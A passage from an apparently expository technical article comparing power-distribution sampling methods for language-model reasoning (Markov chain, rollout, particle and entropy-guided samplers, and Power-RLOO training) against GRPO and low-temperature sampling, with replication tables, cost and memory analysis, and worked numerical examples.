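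The remaining third matters because it is what sampling from the power distribution is supposed to add. Low temperature alone left Qwen2.5-Math-7B 9.5 points behind GRPO on MATH500, and power sampling closed more than half of that gap. On GPQA, it closed most of a smaller gap, but that test is small. The standard error for a single-run score near 35% is about 3.4 points, so the one-point difference between power sampling and GRPO there could easily be chance.

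### A trained model that got worse

The paper's most striking result is the sampler's 59.8-point lead over GRPO for Phi-3.5-mini on HumanEval. Most of that lead reflects a failure of the GRPO training, which lowered Phi's score from 21.3% to 13.4%. Even on the mathematics used for training, GRPO raised accuracy only from 40.0% to 40.6%. Karan and Du say they chose the training settings for Phi to avoid instabilities and improve on the base model.

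In one of the paper's examples, the task was to filter a list of strings, keeping those that start with a given prefix. The GRPO model's program mistakenly checked for two copies of the prefix in a row and failed the tests, while the program from power sampling checked for a single copy.

A better comparison for Phi is low temperature, which power sampling beat by 14.7 points on HumanEval. That would still be the chain's largest improvement in the table, but it also held up worst when another group repeated the experiment.

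### An independent rerun

Zhou and colleagues implemented the same sampler as a baseline for their own method, which chooses cut points differently. They kept ten proposals per block and averaged over eight runs. They used α = 5 for HumanEval, and doubled both the block size and the maximum length for GPQA. The table compares how many points power sampling gained over low-temperature sampling in the two studies.

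| Test | Model | Karan and Du | Zhou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | +5.8 | +4.8 |
| | Qwen2.5-7B | +7.8 | +5.1 |
| | Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | +3.0 | +3.8 |
| HumanEval | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | +6.1 | +4.0 |
| | Qwen2.5-7B | +9.8 | +2.5 |
| | Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | +14.7 | +2.7 |
| GPQA Diamond | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | +3.6 | −0.7 |
| | Qwen2.5-7B | +1.5 | −0.1 |
| | Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | +7.1 | −0.7 |

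Zhou and colleagues replicated the mathematics result well. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, they measured 50.1% with plain sampling, 68.3% at low temperature and 73.1% with the chain, all within two points of the original figures. The chain still helped on HumanEval, but much less for two of the models, and the benefit disappeared on GPQA.

The rerun and the original disagree partly in their baseline scores. With plain sampling and no Markov chain, Phi solved 40.5% of the HumanEval problems in the rerun and 21.3% in the original. A gap that large suggests that the prompts differed, or that the grading program extracted the code differently. Either difference could also change the apparent benefit of the Markov chain sampler.

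The original plain-sampling scores are also odd because the two Qwen models have identical results on HumanEval and GPQA and almost identical ones on MATH500, although one specialises in mathematics. Zhou and colleagues found that the general model scored 35.9% on MATH500, while Karan and Du reported 49.8%. If the lower number is right, the original paper understated its gain for that model. Comparisons with low-temperature sampling don't depend on the plain-sampling scores, which is another reason to prefer them.

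### Everyday requests

AlpacaEval tests whether sharpening helps where no program can check the response. Karan and Du used a milder proposal temperature of 0.5 here because it worked better. Power sampling scored above GRPO for all three models. For Qwen2.5-7B, low temperature reduced the score from 7.05 to 5.29, while power sampling raised it to 8.59. For Phi, however, low temperature alone scored highest.

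These effects are modest, and the measure relies on another language model's preferences. The mathematics model won fewer than 3% of its comparisons under every method, so its scores are weak evidence about general helpfulness. The results do show that the method runs on questions without a checkable answer.

### Longer answers without a reward for length

Training for reasoning often makes responses longer. On MATH500, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's responses averaged 600 tokens before training and 671 after GRPO. Power sampling raised the average to 679 without this training, which surprised Karan and Du because the method doesn't explicitly favor long responses. Each extra token lowers a response's probability, and raising that probability to the fourth power makes the penalty steeper, so one might even expect shorter answers.

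However, the penalty is small when the extra tokens are predictable. At α = 4, a token with probability 0.5 multiplies a response's weight by 1/16, while one with probability 0.999 multiplies it by 0.996. Seventy-nine such predictable tokens would together multiply the weight by about 0.73, a much smaller penalty than that of the single token with probability 0.5. A solution that spells out routine steps can therefore be more probable than a shorter one with a few uncertain steps. This may explain the lengths, though Karan and Du did not test it.

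The paper checked that the sampler moves toward responses with high probability under the base model. With log-probabilities divided by length, power sampling's responses scored higher than ordinary samples from the base model but still covered a fairly wide range. GRPO's responses clustered at the top of the scale, even though the scores came from the base model rather than the GRPO-trained one.

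### More steps and larger exponents

With no proposals, the algorithm is just sampling at temperature 1/4. Going from none to two proposals per block raised the Qwen models' accuracy on MATH500 by 3 to 4 points. Going from two to ten added at most another 3 to 4, and more than ten made little difference. By the formula for computation, two proposals per block take a fifth as much as ten, so about half the benefit is available for less than twice the computation of ordinary sampling.

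The accuracy curve cannot show whether the chain reached the power distribution or settled on one line of reasoning and rarely left it, because either would produce a plateau after ten steps.

The exponent α mattered little once it was above 2. As α goes to infinity, the procedure becomes a hill climb, accepting a rewrite only when it is more probable than the current text. Karan and Du expected an intermediate exponent to do best, because a more probable solution is more likely to be right but not certain to be, so maximizing probability can go past the point of best accuracy.

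### Several attempts

The second half of the claim concerns pass@k. GRPO models often do well on the first attempt but gain little from further attempts, because their responses resemble one another. In Karan and Du's tests of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH500, GRPO's pass@k curve flattened as k grew. Power sampling scored higher than GRPO at every k above 1, and higher than the base model until the two met at large k.

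The results on GPQA were similar. HumanEval was less clear-cut, since GRPO stayed ahead of the base model until k reached 16. Karan and Du suggest that programming problems accept many different solutions, so a loss of variety takes more attempts to show up. They also sharpened less for HumanEval than for the other two tests, lowering the exponent to 1.67, which gave somewhat better results at small k.

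Comparing the two methods at the same number of attempts leaves out a large difference in tokens generated. By Karan and Du's own multiplier, sixteen responses from power sampling take as many tokens as about 141 plain ones. Someone who can check answers could use those tokens for 141 attempts from the base model, whose curve is still rising at sixteen. Because the curves meet at large k, that person has a reason to prefer plain sampling. Power sampling helps most when someone needs a good first answer and can't check it.

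## How did later samplers reduce the cost?

The Markov chain sampler generates its proposals one after another, so it makes poor use of a graphics processor, which can extend dozens of texts at once in little more time than it takes to extend one. Three kinds of sampler from 2026 are designed to be more efficient. The first estimates the lookahead factor directly, the second extends many responses in parallel, and the third keeps the Markov chain but cuts the text in better places.

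### Estimating the lookahead factor with rollouts

Ji and colleagues estimate the lookahead factor ζ, which low-temperature sampling leaves out, with rollouts. These are trial continuations that the model writes and the sampler then throws away. Their method, Scalable Power Sampling, chooses the next token as follows:

1. Take the eight most probable candidates for the next token.
2. Write eight rollouts after each candidate, sampling from the unmodified base model.
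3. Raise each rollout's probability to the power α − 1 and average the eight results. This average is the estimate of ζ for that candidate.
4. Multiply the estimate by the candidate's own probability raised to the power α, rescale over the eight candidates, and draw one.

In the two-token example, any rollout after token a has probability 1 and any rollout after token b has probability 1/3. At α = 2 these probabilities equal ζ exactly, so one rollout per candidate is enough to give token a its correct share of 0.571.

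The example is easy because the futures after b are equally likely. If b instead led to one future with probability 0.90 and ten with probability 0.01 each, the true value of ζ would be 0.811, but a single rollout would give 0.90 nine times in ten and 0.01 otherwise. Estimates on real text are much noisier. At α = 4 the sampler averages the cubes of the rollouts' probabilities, so a rollout ten times as probable as another counts a thousand times as much, and one unusually probable rollout can dominate the estimate.

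There is also a systematic error. Each estimate of ζ is right on average, but the sampler divides by a sum of such estimates, and the average of a ratio is not the ratio of the averages. With M rollouts per candidate, the resulting bias is roughly c/M for some constant c. Ji and colleagues remove most of it with the jackknife, an old statistical technique. They recompute the token's probability M times, leaving out a different rollout each time. These versions have a bias of about c/(M − 1), so if P is the true probability, then

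M × (P + c/M) − (M − 1) × (P + c/(M − 1)) = P.

With the jackknife, the remaining bias shrinks as 1/M² instead of 1/M when M is large. The worst-case constants that Ji and colleagues derive grow exponentially with the length of the text still to be written, though they consider that case unrealistic. In their experiments, removing the jackknife lowered accuracy by 4.29% on average.

Doing this for every token would take an impractical amount of computation. A 600-token answer would need 64 rollouts at each position, or about 11.5 million tokens if every rollout ran to the end. The experiments therefore used a version that works in blocks of 192 tokens. It draws several candidate blocks from the base model, keeps the eight most probable, generates eight rollouts of limited length after each, and picks one block.

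Ji and colleagues acknowledge that dropping candidates and shortening rollouts both add bias, which they cannot bound without further assumptions about the model. The block version also weights candidate blocks by their probability to the power α, even though the base model was already more likely to produce the probable ones. Because two random blocks of 192 tokens rarely coincide, this counts the preference for probable text twice and pushes the block's effective exponent from α toward α + 1.

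The rollout method's reported accuracy is still at least as good as the Markov chain's. Each cell below gives the percentage of correct answers for the chain, then for the rollout method.

| Model | MATH500 | HumanEval | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 70.6 / 70.8 | 62.2 / 75.6 | 31.8 / 34.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 74.8 / 75.8 | 57.3 / 60.4 | 38.9 / 40.9 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 42.4 / 46.4 | 47.0 / 48.7 | 34.5 / 36.4 |
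| Qwen2.5-32B | 73.8 / 74.8 | 56.7 / 79.3 | 38.3 / 42.9 |

I would not read much into the 13.4-point lead for Qwen2.5-7B on HumanEval.

 

The chain's score there is the one Karan and Du published. *Power-SMC* reports 76.2% for the same chain, model and test with a different evaluation setup, so most of the lead probably comes from prompts or grading. On MATH500, the three Qwen models gained a point or less. Plain majority voting over sixteen responses scored 78.9% on that test for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, higher than either sampler.

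The gain in speed is clearer. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH500, the chain took 2.5 minutes per problem and the rollout method took 0.22, making it about 11 times faster. The speedup was the same for the 32-billion-parameter model, from 4.1 minutes to 0.36. The headline figure of "over 10×" describes these favourable cases, but for DeepSeek-Math-7B on GPQA the speedup was only 2.5 times, from 0.63 minutes to 0.25.

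### Growing many responses in parallel

*Power-SMC* avoids rollouts by using Sequential Monte Carlo. The sampler generates 64 responses, called particles, in parallel and gives each a weight that corrects for the way it was generated. From time to time, it copies particles with high weights and drops those with low weights. At the end, it draws one response at random, with probability proportional to its weight.

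The weight is the ratio between what the sampler wants and what it does. It wants a partial response to appear in proportion to its probability raised to the power α. If it draws each token v after text s from some proposal distribution q(v | s), every new token multiplies the particle's weight by

ω = p(v | s)^α / q(v | s).

The designer can choose q freely, as long as it gives every possible token some probability. Suppose the sampler draws tokens at temperature 1/α. Then q(v | s) = p(v | s)^α / D(s), where D(s) is the sum of p(w | s)^α over the vocabulary, the same quantity that decided acceptance in the Markov chain. The numerators cancel and leave

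ω = D(s).

The factor depends on the text so far but not on the token just drawn. No other proposal that depends only on the text so far has this property. The average of ω under q equals D(s) for every q, so ω has no random variation only if it equals D(s) for every token. This requires q to be the temperature formula.

Other proposals can fail badly. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues tested α = 4 with particles drawn from the model at temperature 1. After 64 tokens, the random choice of tokens alone made the log-weights of two particles differ by about 37, which means one weight was more than 10^15 times the other. One particle then held essentially all the weight, regardless of the quality of the others.

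In the two-token example at α = 2, sampling at temperature 1/2 picks a with probability 4/13 and b with probability 9/13, so of thirteen particles, on average four start with a and nine with b. The first token multiplies every weight by 0.40² + 0.60² = 0.52. The second token multiplies the weights by 1 after a, where the continuation is certain, and by 1/3 after b. The four a particles then have a combined weight of 4 × 0.52, and the nine b particles have 3 × 0.52. The share of a is therefore 4/7, or 0.571, as the power distribution requires.

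The correction is incomplete with few particles because it can only add weight to particles that were sampled. With one particle, the sampler returns *a* 30.8% of the time, exactly as low-temperature sampling does. This rises to 41.4% with two particles and 49.0% with four.

### When to copy, and when to start sharpening

In a long response, the factors D(s) multiply over hundreds of tokens. Particles that pass through uncertain stretches lose weight, and a few confident ones can end up with nearly all of it. The sampler tracks this with the effective sample size, which it computes by rescaling the weights to add up to 1, then dividing 1 by the sum of their squares. For 64 particles, the result is 64 if the weights are all equal and 1 if one particle has all the weight. In the example above, the thirteen particles finish with an effective sample size of 9.8.

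*Power-SMC* checks every 64 tokens and resamples when the effective size falls below half the number of particles. Resampling copies and drops particles according to their weights, then resets the weights to be equal. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH500 was 76.2% with this rule, 72.6% without resampling, and 75.2% with resampling at every check.

The sampler also raises the exponent gradually, from 1 to 4 over the first 100 tokens. Each time the exponent rises, the sampler multiplies each particle's weight by the probability of its text so far, raised to the power of the increase. These corrections add up to the full exponent, so the final target stays the same, but the particles can develop different openings before their weights diverge.

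Applying the full exponent from the first token reduced accuracy to 74.0%. The effective sample size had already fallen to 14.5 by the first check, compared with 27.5 under the gradual schedule. Raising the exponent more slowly, over 400 tokens, kept more particles but gave 75.4% accuracy, probably because weak openings survived for too long.

The schedule may matter more for models already trained to reason at length. Qwen3-4B, a small model of this kind, solved 46.8% of HumanEval problems with plain sampling. Its score fell to 40.8% with low temperature and 45.7% with the Markov chain, but rose to 50.6% with the particle sampler. *Power-SMC* attributes the losses to sharpening that cuts the model's reasoning short.

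### What the particle sampler achieved

The experiments covered four models and four tests: MATH500, HumanEval, GPQA and GSM8K. The particle sampler scored higher than the Markov chain in 13 of the 16 combinations. It scored lower in the other three, all on GPQA, by 0.5 to 1.1 points, or about two questions at most. The largest gain was 6.1 points, for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on GSM8K.

On MATH500, the gains were between 0.6 and 1.6 points. The chain's scores for the three models that Karan and Du tested are identical to the ones they reported, so the comparison probably combines runs from two groups. The results support the claim that the particle sampler is as accurate as the chain, but they are weak evidence that it is more accurate.

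For Qwen2.5-7B on MATH500, the chain took 28.3 times as long as plain generation and the particle sampler took 1.61 times as long, which gives the headline speed-up of 17.6. Across all 16 combinations, the speed-up ranged from about 5 to about 40. In two GPQA settings, the particle sampler finished sooner than plain generation, presumably because its responses were shorter, since extra particles cannot make a step faster.

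### Selecting particles by their future

The weights in *Power-SMC* reflect only the text already written. After the first token of the two-token example, all thirteen particles have the same weight, 0.52, although those starting with "a" have much better prospects under the power distribution. Resampling at that point would treat them all alike.

Auxiliary Particle Power Sampling, one of the baselines in *Sample Where You Struggle* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026), selects particles by their estimated future value. In the classical auxiliary particle method, the sampler multiplies each particle's weight by an estimate of its future value, chooses which particles to copy based on the result, and then divides the estimate back out so that the target distribution does not change.

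The ideal estimate is the lookahead factor. In the example it is 1 for a and 1/3 for b, so resampling would assign about 4/7 of the particles to a before any had a second token. The approach combines particles with the idea behind rollouts. It also shares their difficulty, because a poor estimate can eliminate a good particle before later text raises its weight.

### Cutting where the model is uncertain

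The remaining samplers keep Metropolis–Hastings but change where the program cuts the text. Cuts chosen uniformly at random often land in routine passages, where regenerating the text usually changes nothing. Suppose each position in a 100-token passage has two possible tokens, with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. At temperature 1/4, the likelier token's probability rises to 0.99985, so regenerating all 100 tokens reproduces the same passage 98.5% of the time. Where two continuations are equally likely, by contrast, regenerating the text switches to the other one half the time.

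Zhou and colleagues look for such points using the Shannon entropy of the next-token distribution, which the model already computes during generation. Entropy often stays high for several tokens after a choice, while the model generates the text that follows from it. They therefore choose cuts with probability proportional to the increase in entropy from the previous position, counting decreases as zero and raising the result to a power β. Setting β to 0 gives uniform cuts again.

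For example, six successive positions might have entropies of 0.1, 0.1, 2.1, 1.6, 1.3 and 0.1. A sampler that chose where to cut in proportion to entropy would pick the third position, where the choice arises, only 40% of the time, while one that used the increase in entropy from the previous position would always pick it.

Uneven cuts require a correction to the acceptance rule, because the chance of choosing a given cut can differ between the old text and the new one. If the old text has two equally large increases and the new one has four, the program picks a particular cut with probability 1/2 when moving from old to new and 1/4 when moving back, so it must halve the acceptance ratio. Zhou and colleagues include this factor, so their chain still has the power distribution as its long-run target.

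To test whether entropy increases mark real decisions, they generated one solution to each MATH500 problem, cut it at five positions with large increases and five with very small ones, and rewrote the ending 16 times from each cut. They conclude that the increases are a useful proxy for decision points. They also prove, in a simplified model of reasoning as a branching tree, that the time their chain needs grows with the number of decisions, whereas with uniform cuts it can grow with the number of tokens.

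Across five models and four tests, including the 2026 AIME, they report consistently higher accuracy than with uniform cuts. Choosing cuts this way takes no additional model computation but doesn't change the number of proposals, so it improves accuracy for a similar amount of work.

Guo and colleagues also aim to speed up sampling. On HumanEval, they found that 56.7% of blocks had low entropy throughout. Their Entropy-Guided Power Sampling skips the proposals for these blocks. In the other blocks, it cuts at or slightly before high-entropy positions, so that the model can also rephrase the text leading up to a decision. One version can cut anywhere in the text so far, while another, which needs less compute, can cut only in the current block.

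Each step also tries five new endings in parallel instead of one. Let w be the ordinary acceptance ratio of an ending. The program picks one of the five with probability proportional to w, and accepts it with probability

A = min{ 1, W / (W − w + 1) },

where W is the sum of all five ratios and w now belongs to the ending it picked. If all five have a ratio of 1/8, the chance of accepting is 0.625/1.5, or about 42%, compared with 12.5% for a single try.

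This method only approximates the power distribution, since it skips blocks and leaves out the correction for uneven cuts. Guo and colleagues measured the missing correction and found that it was mostly near zero. They could not distinguish the version with local cuts from the original chain in a statistical test on the likelihood of the responses. The version with unrestricted cuts produced more probable responses, so it seems to sharpen somewhat more.

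For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the paper reports 75.8% on MATH500, 62.2% on HumanEval and 42.4% on GPQA, with speed-ups of up to 12.6 times over the chain. The speed comparison is fairer than one across papers because both methods were timed on the same inference software. The new method's accuracy was best or tied for best in five of nine combinations of model and test, but this comparison is less controlled because the competing scores came from other papers.

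Depth-entropy guidance uses a different kind of uncertainty and changes the target distribution instead of the cuts. One can read a provisional next-token distribution from each layer of a language model, and in stronger reasoners these distributions tend to stay spread out until later layers. The method uses this pattern to compute a depth D for each response, then samples in proportion to p^α × exp(βD), where β sets how much depth counts. It is meant to improve accuracy, not speed, and adds a few per cent to the chain's running time. D is barely better than chance at predicting whether a single response is correct.

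### Less waiting, but not always less work

A method can finish sooner while generating more text. The table shows this for a 679-token answer, the average length in Karan and Du's MATH500 experiments, with token counts given as multiples of that length. The counts are based on the assumptions that rollouts are as long as a block and that entropy guidance skips half the blocks and cuts only within the current block.

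| Method | Tokens generated | Tokens generated in sequence | Texts in progress at once | Reported speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Markov chain, uniform cuts | 15 | 15 | 1 | – |
| Rollouts | 60 or more | about 2 | 64 | 2.5 to 11 |
| Particles | 64 | 1 | 64 | 5 to 40 |
| Entropy-guided chain | up to 26 | up to 6 | 5 | up to 12.6 |

The particle and rollout methods generate about four times as many tokens as the original chain, but they are faster because they generate them in parallel. Running 64 particles took 1.61 times as long as generating a single response, so if the responses were equally long, the processor produced tokens about 40 times as fast.

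This advantage depends on spare processor capacity. Someone with one question and an otherwise idle processor gets an answer much sooner from particles than from a Markov chain. For a company whose processors are already busy serving many users, 64 particles would cost closer to 64 times as much as one response. A researcher with 500 questions could run one Markov chain per question in parallel, and might finish the whole set sooner than with particles.

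Longer answers favor the particles, because the chain's total tokens grow with the square of the answer's length, while the particles' total grows only in proportion to it. With ten proposals per block of 192 tokens, the chain generates more tokens in total than 64 particles once the answer exceeds about 4,600 tokens. *Power-SMC* estimates that a 2,048-token response takes the chain about 83 times as much compute as plain generation, but that assumes blocks of 64 tokens. With Karan and Du's blocks of 192, the same formula gives about 30 times.

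Parallel methods also need more memory. For each text in progress, the processor stores intermediate results for the earlier tokens, known as the key-value cache, to avoid recomputing them. *Power-SMC* saves memory by processing the prompt once and by letting copied particles share a cache until their texts diverge. After resampling, the 64 particles typically descended from only about 14 distinct particles. On MATH500, Qwen2.5-7B needed 18.4 gigabytes with particles, 16.5 with the chain and 15.5 with plain generation. These are averages over prompts with fairly short solutions, and the gap would widen for long ones.

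Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues do the extra work once, during training, rather than for every question. Their method, on-policy power distillation, runs the particle sampler on training questions and adjusts the model's weights toward the responses the sampler favours. It needs no reference answers, but it is no longer training-free. On MATH500, a single response from the trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B recovered 94% of the gain that sixteen particles give the original model, and scored 2.4 points above the published result for 64 particles.

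## Do the samplers reach the power distribution, and does it matter?

With unlimited computation, the Markov chain, rollout and particle samplers would all draw exactly from the power distribution, but they stop after ten proposals per block, eight rollouts per candidate or 64 particles. Talwar and colleagues argued in October 2026 that none gets close to the power distribution on such budgets, and that the samplers improve accuracy just by keeping text to which the model assigns high probability. They then trained a model to match the power distribution, to test whether reaching it would help.

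### Chains that stall

Talwar and colleagues ran Markov chains for 400 steps, about ten times as many as Karan and Du's sampler takes for a four-block solution, and tracked the probability of the current text. At higher α, the chains stayed longer at the same high-probability text. They also behaved more like a greedy hill climber, a version of the algorithm that doesn't correct for some texts being more likely to be proposed than others. Talwar and colleagues conclude that the chain accepts new text almost entirely because it is more probable than the old.

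How far this applies to the original sampler depends on the proposals, and the paper does not state their temperature. If they come from the base model at temperature 1, the acceptance ratio is

(p(y′ | x) / p(y | x))^(α − 1),

so likelihood decides everything, and a larger α makes the decision more extreme. But Karan and Du drew their proposals at temperature 1/α. The powered likelihoods then cancel, which leaves only the denominators D along the two endings.

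Suppose a new ending differs from the old one in a single token, the model gave the old token probability 0.9 and the new token 0.1, and all the D values match. At α = 4, a chain with temperature-1 proposals accepts the new ending one time in 729. A chain with temperature-1/4 proposals always accepts it, because D at that position is the same whichever token comes next. The new token stays rare only because the chain proposes it about once in 6,600 tries. A hill climber, by contrast, would never accept the new ending.

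The original sampler therefore doesn't simply move toward higher likelihood, but it could still stall. At α = 4, it would accept an ending with three more 50/50 splits between two tokens than the current ending only about one time in 500. At a low temperature, the program also picks the most likely token most of the time, so endings with high D values tend to be more probable anyway. Measuring how much the published sampler stalls would require running the same 400-step test with proposals known to be at temperature 1/α.

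*Explore Broadly, Reason Sharply* (2026) proposes parallel tempering as one remedy for slow chains. This method runs a second chain with a lower exponent alongside the first. The second chain samples from a flatter distribution, so it moves more freely, and the program occasionally proposes swapping the two chains' texts. If the second chain has found a more probable solution, the first can jump to it without passing through less probable versions on the way.

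### One rollout outweighs the rest

Ji and colleagues estimate the lookahead factor by averaging over rollouts, and one unusually probable rollout can dominate that average. Talwar and colleagues argue from a calculation that this is normally what happens. The terms in the average can differ by hundreds of nats (a nat is a unit of natural logarithms, and a difference of one nat is a factor of about 2.7).

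The sampler then roughly picks the block whose best rollout is most probable, regardless of the exponent. The jackknife cannot fix this, because leaving out one rollout at a time removes small errors from an average but does not help when a single term makes up nearly all of it.

Talwar and colleagues did not run the rollout method in their accuracy tests, so they did not measure how much this matters for its answers.

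### Particles with few ancestors

One run of the particle sampler, *Power-SMC*, was measured with 64 particles at α = 4. Each resampling reset the effective sample size to 64, and it fell to about 8 within the next 64 tokens. By the end, the particles shared only six distinct prefixes.

Very small differences between particles can cause a collapse like this. Under *Power-SMC*, a particle's log-weight is −(α − 1) times the sum of the Rényi entropies of its next-token distributions. If the log-weights are roughly normally distributed with variance σ², the effective sample size is about 64 × exp(−σ²). A fall to 8 then corresponds to a standard deviation of 1.44 in the log-weights, or 0.48 nats in the summed entropies. An even choice between two tokens has an entropy of 0.69 nats, so one extra choice of this kind in 64 tokens separates two particles by more than that. The variance grows roughly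 in proportion to text length, so after another 64 tokens without resampling, one particle would hold nearly all the weight.

*Power-SMC* reports a milder decline. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH500, the effective sample size averaged 18.3 when resampling began. Its sampler raises the exponent gradually over the first 100 tokens, which Talwar and colleagues do not mention doing in their runs. The gradual start could explain a difference early in a response but not later, when both use the full exponent.

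The effective sample size measures only how evenly the weight is spread, so it can be 64 even when all 64 particles are identical. *Chopthin-Consensus Power Sampling* (Ahmadi, Azizi and colleagues, 2026), which shares several authors with *Power-SMC*, therefore counts distinct responses. With 32 particles and α = 2, Qwen2.5-Math-7B ended with an average of 13.0 distinct responses per MATH500 problem.

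Ahmadi and colleagues replaced the resampling step with Chopthin, a method that lets the largest weight be up to 5.8 times the smallest instead of making all weights equal. Light particles are then more likely to survive. The number of distinct responses rose to 15.2, and across three models and five tests, the final population contained a correct answer more often in 13 of the 15 combinations. But drawing one response according to its weight became more accurate in only seven combinations and less accurate in six. They conclude that a particle's weight poorly predicts whether its answer is correct.

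Talwar and colleagues also found that on one MATH500 question, the particles' log-probabilities stayed in nearly the same narrow band whether α was 1.5, 2 or 4. Karan and Du had reported that their own sampler's accuracy barely changes once α is above 2, and took this as a sign of robustness. The finding by Talwar and colleagues suggests another explanation, which is that the samplers may hardly respond to the exponent.

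A narrow band is weaker evidence if all the responses come from one population, because closely related responses resemble one another. Responses from separate runs may vary much more. *Power-SMC* used independent runs to measure pass@k for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH500, and about 98% of problems had a correct response within 16 attempts. The Markov chain's pass@k curve was almost identical, which *Power-SMC* presents as confirmation that both methods target the same distribution. But two samplers that merely favour likely text could also produce matching curves.

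### A control without weights

If the samplers work by keeping likely text, a program that does only that should do about as well. Talwar and colleagues built such a program, best-of-N with resampling. It writes 16 responses in parallel at temperature 1/4. Every 64 tokens, it keeps the four most probable so far and copies them to get back to 16. It does not use importance weights and is not designed to sample from the power distribution.

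They also ran ordinary best-of-N, which completes the low-temperature responses and picks the one with the highest log-probability, either in total or averaged per token. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, with α = 4 where the method uses an exponent. Power-RLOO is the trained model discussed below.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B-Base, MATH500 | Qwen2.5-7B-Base, GPQA | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, MATH500 | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GPQA | Phi-3.5-mini, MATH500 | Phi-3.5-mini, GPQA |
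|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 39.0 | 28.6 | 73.1 | 35.9 | 38.9 | 29.1 |
| Low temperature | 63.1 | 31.4 | 75.4 | 35.1 | 41.7 | 29.4 |
| *Power-SMC* | 70.6 | 31.9 | 76.9 | 35.8 | 46.6 | 28.0 |
| Best-of-N, average | 67.2 | 32.2 | 77.0 | 36.5 | 43.8 | 28.7 |
| Best-of-N, total | 62.6 | 32.2 | 75.9 | 36.5 | 43.8 | 28.6 |
| Best-of-N with resampling | 70.0 | 29.7 | 76.9 | 32.6 | 45.6 | 26.5 |
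| Power-RLOO | – | – | 78.4 | 41.0 | 43.6 | 29.2 |

On MATH500 the control supports their argument well. It scored 70.0% with the base model, against 70.6% for *Power-SMC*, and was at most one point behind with the other two models, so correct importance weights seem to add very little. On GPQA the control scored 1.5 to 3.2 points below *Power-SMC*, but *Power-SMC* never beat low-temperature sampling by more than 0.7 points, so there was hardly any gain to reproduce.

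Ordinary best-of-N is a less convincing substitute. For the base model on MATH500, *Power-SMC* gained 7.5 points over low temperature. Picking the finished response with the highest average log-probability per token recovered 4.1 of those points, while picking by total log-probability recovered none, probably because the total penalises long responses. The control also ranks by total, but the unfinished responses all have the same length at each check, so length cannot distort the ranking among them.

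*Power-SMC* reports a similar shortfall for best-of-N. On MATH500 with Qwen2.5-7B, choosing the response with the highest total log-probability among 64 ordinary samples gave 67.0%, while the particle sampler reached 71.5%. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the scores were 71.4% and 76.1%. The particle method therefore seems to work largely because it chooses among partial responses during generation.

### Log-probability as a reward

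None of these comparisons shows what would happen if a method reached the power distribution. Talwar and colleagues tested this by using the power distribution as a training target. They relied on a result that Tomihari and Sato had already published in May 2026, that the power distribution is the optimal solution to a standard reinforcement learning problem.

In that problem, a model π earns a reward r(y) for each response and pays a penalty for moving away from the base model p. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log π(y | x) − log p(y | x) over responses drawn from π. It is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. With β setting the strength of the penalty, training tries to maximise

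J(π) = E_π[r(y)] − β × KL(π ‖ p),

where E_π is an average over responses from π. Now let the reward be the response's own log-probability under the base model, r(y) = log p(y | x), and write α for 1 + 1/β. Collecting the terms gives

J(π) = β × E_π[α log p(y | x) − log π(y | x)].

By the definition of the power distribution, α log p(y | x) equals log P_α(y | x) + log Z. Substituting this gives

J(π) = β × (log Z − KL(π ‖ P_α)).

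Training cannot change Z, so it can raise J only by bringing π closer to P_α, and J is highest when the two are equal. A penalty of β = 1/3 corresponds to α = 4, and a weaker penalty corresponds to a larger α.

In the two-token example from earlier sections, with α = 2, β is 1 and Z is 0.28, so no model can score above log 0.28, or −1.27. The base model scores −1.33, sampling at temperature 1/2 scores −1.41, and always giving the response that starts with *a* scores −1.83.

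This reward does not include correctness. Tomihari and Sato show that the effect of raising α on accuracy depends on the covariance between correctness and log-probability under the power distribution. Raising α a little improves accuracy if, among the responses that distribution favours, the correct ones have higher log-probabilities on average than the wrong ones. If the correct ones have lower log-probabilities, a sampler that tracks the target more closely becomes less accurate as α rises.

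### Training a model to match the target

Talwar and colleagues call their training method Power-RLOO, after REINFORCE leave-one-out, an established reinforcement learning algorithm. It isn't training-free, but they use it mainly to test the target distribution. Training adjusts a small set of added weights, called an adapter, and leaves the base model frozen.

For each question, the model writes 32 responses. Each token has a penalty, log π − α log p. For each token, the method adds up the penalties from that position to the end of the response, then subtracts the average total from the same position in the other 31 responses. It then makes tokens with below-average totals more likely. Minimising the expected penalty is the same as maximising J.

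The model draws its tokens at temperature 1/α throughout, so before training it does exactly what low-temperature sampling does. The adapter then has to learn only the lookahead factor, which means adding (1/α) × log ζ(v) to the raw score of each token v, up to a constant. In the two-token example at α = 2, ζ is 1 for *a* and 1/3 for *b*, so the adapter would have to raise the score of *a* by 0.55 relative to *b*. Training went through α = 1.5, 2, 3 and 4, with 200 steps at each value and 320 responses per step.

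The trained model has an advantage over the samplers, because one can calculate its probabilities and track its loss, which equals KL(π ‖ P_α) − log Z. A falling loss means the model is getting closer to the power distribution. But Z is unknown, so the loss alone doesn't show how far the model still is from that distribution.

This divergence also penalizes missing parts of the target only lightly. A model that reproduced half of the power distribution perfectly and never produced the other half would have a divergence of only log 2, or 0.69 nats. On the question where *Power-SMC* barely responded to α, Power-RLOO's responses became more probable as α rose, as they should. This is good evidence that training moved the model in the right direction, but it cannot show that the model covers the whole target.

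### Better for one model, unusable for another

On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model already trained to follow instructions, Power-RLOO scored highest of any method on both tests. It reached 78.4% on MATH500, 3.0 points above low temperature and 1.5 above *Power-SMC*. On GPQA it reached 41.0%, 5.9 points above low temperature, or about twelve more questions out of 198.

Phi-3.5-mini gained much less. Power-RLOO scored 43.6% on MATH500, compared with 41.7% for low temperature and 46.6% for *Power-SMC*, and it made no real difference on GPQA. Talwar and colleagues suggest that sharpening works best when the model is already fairly good at the task.

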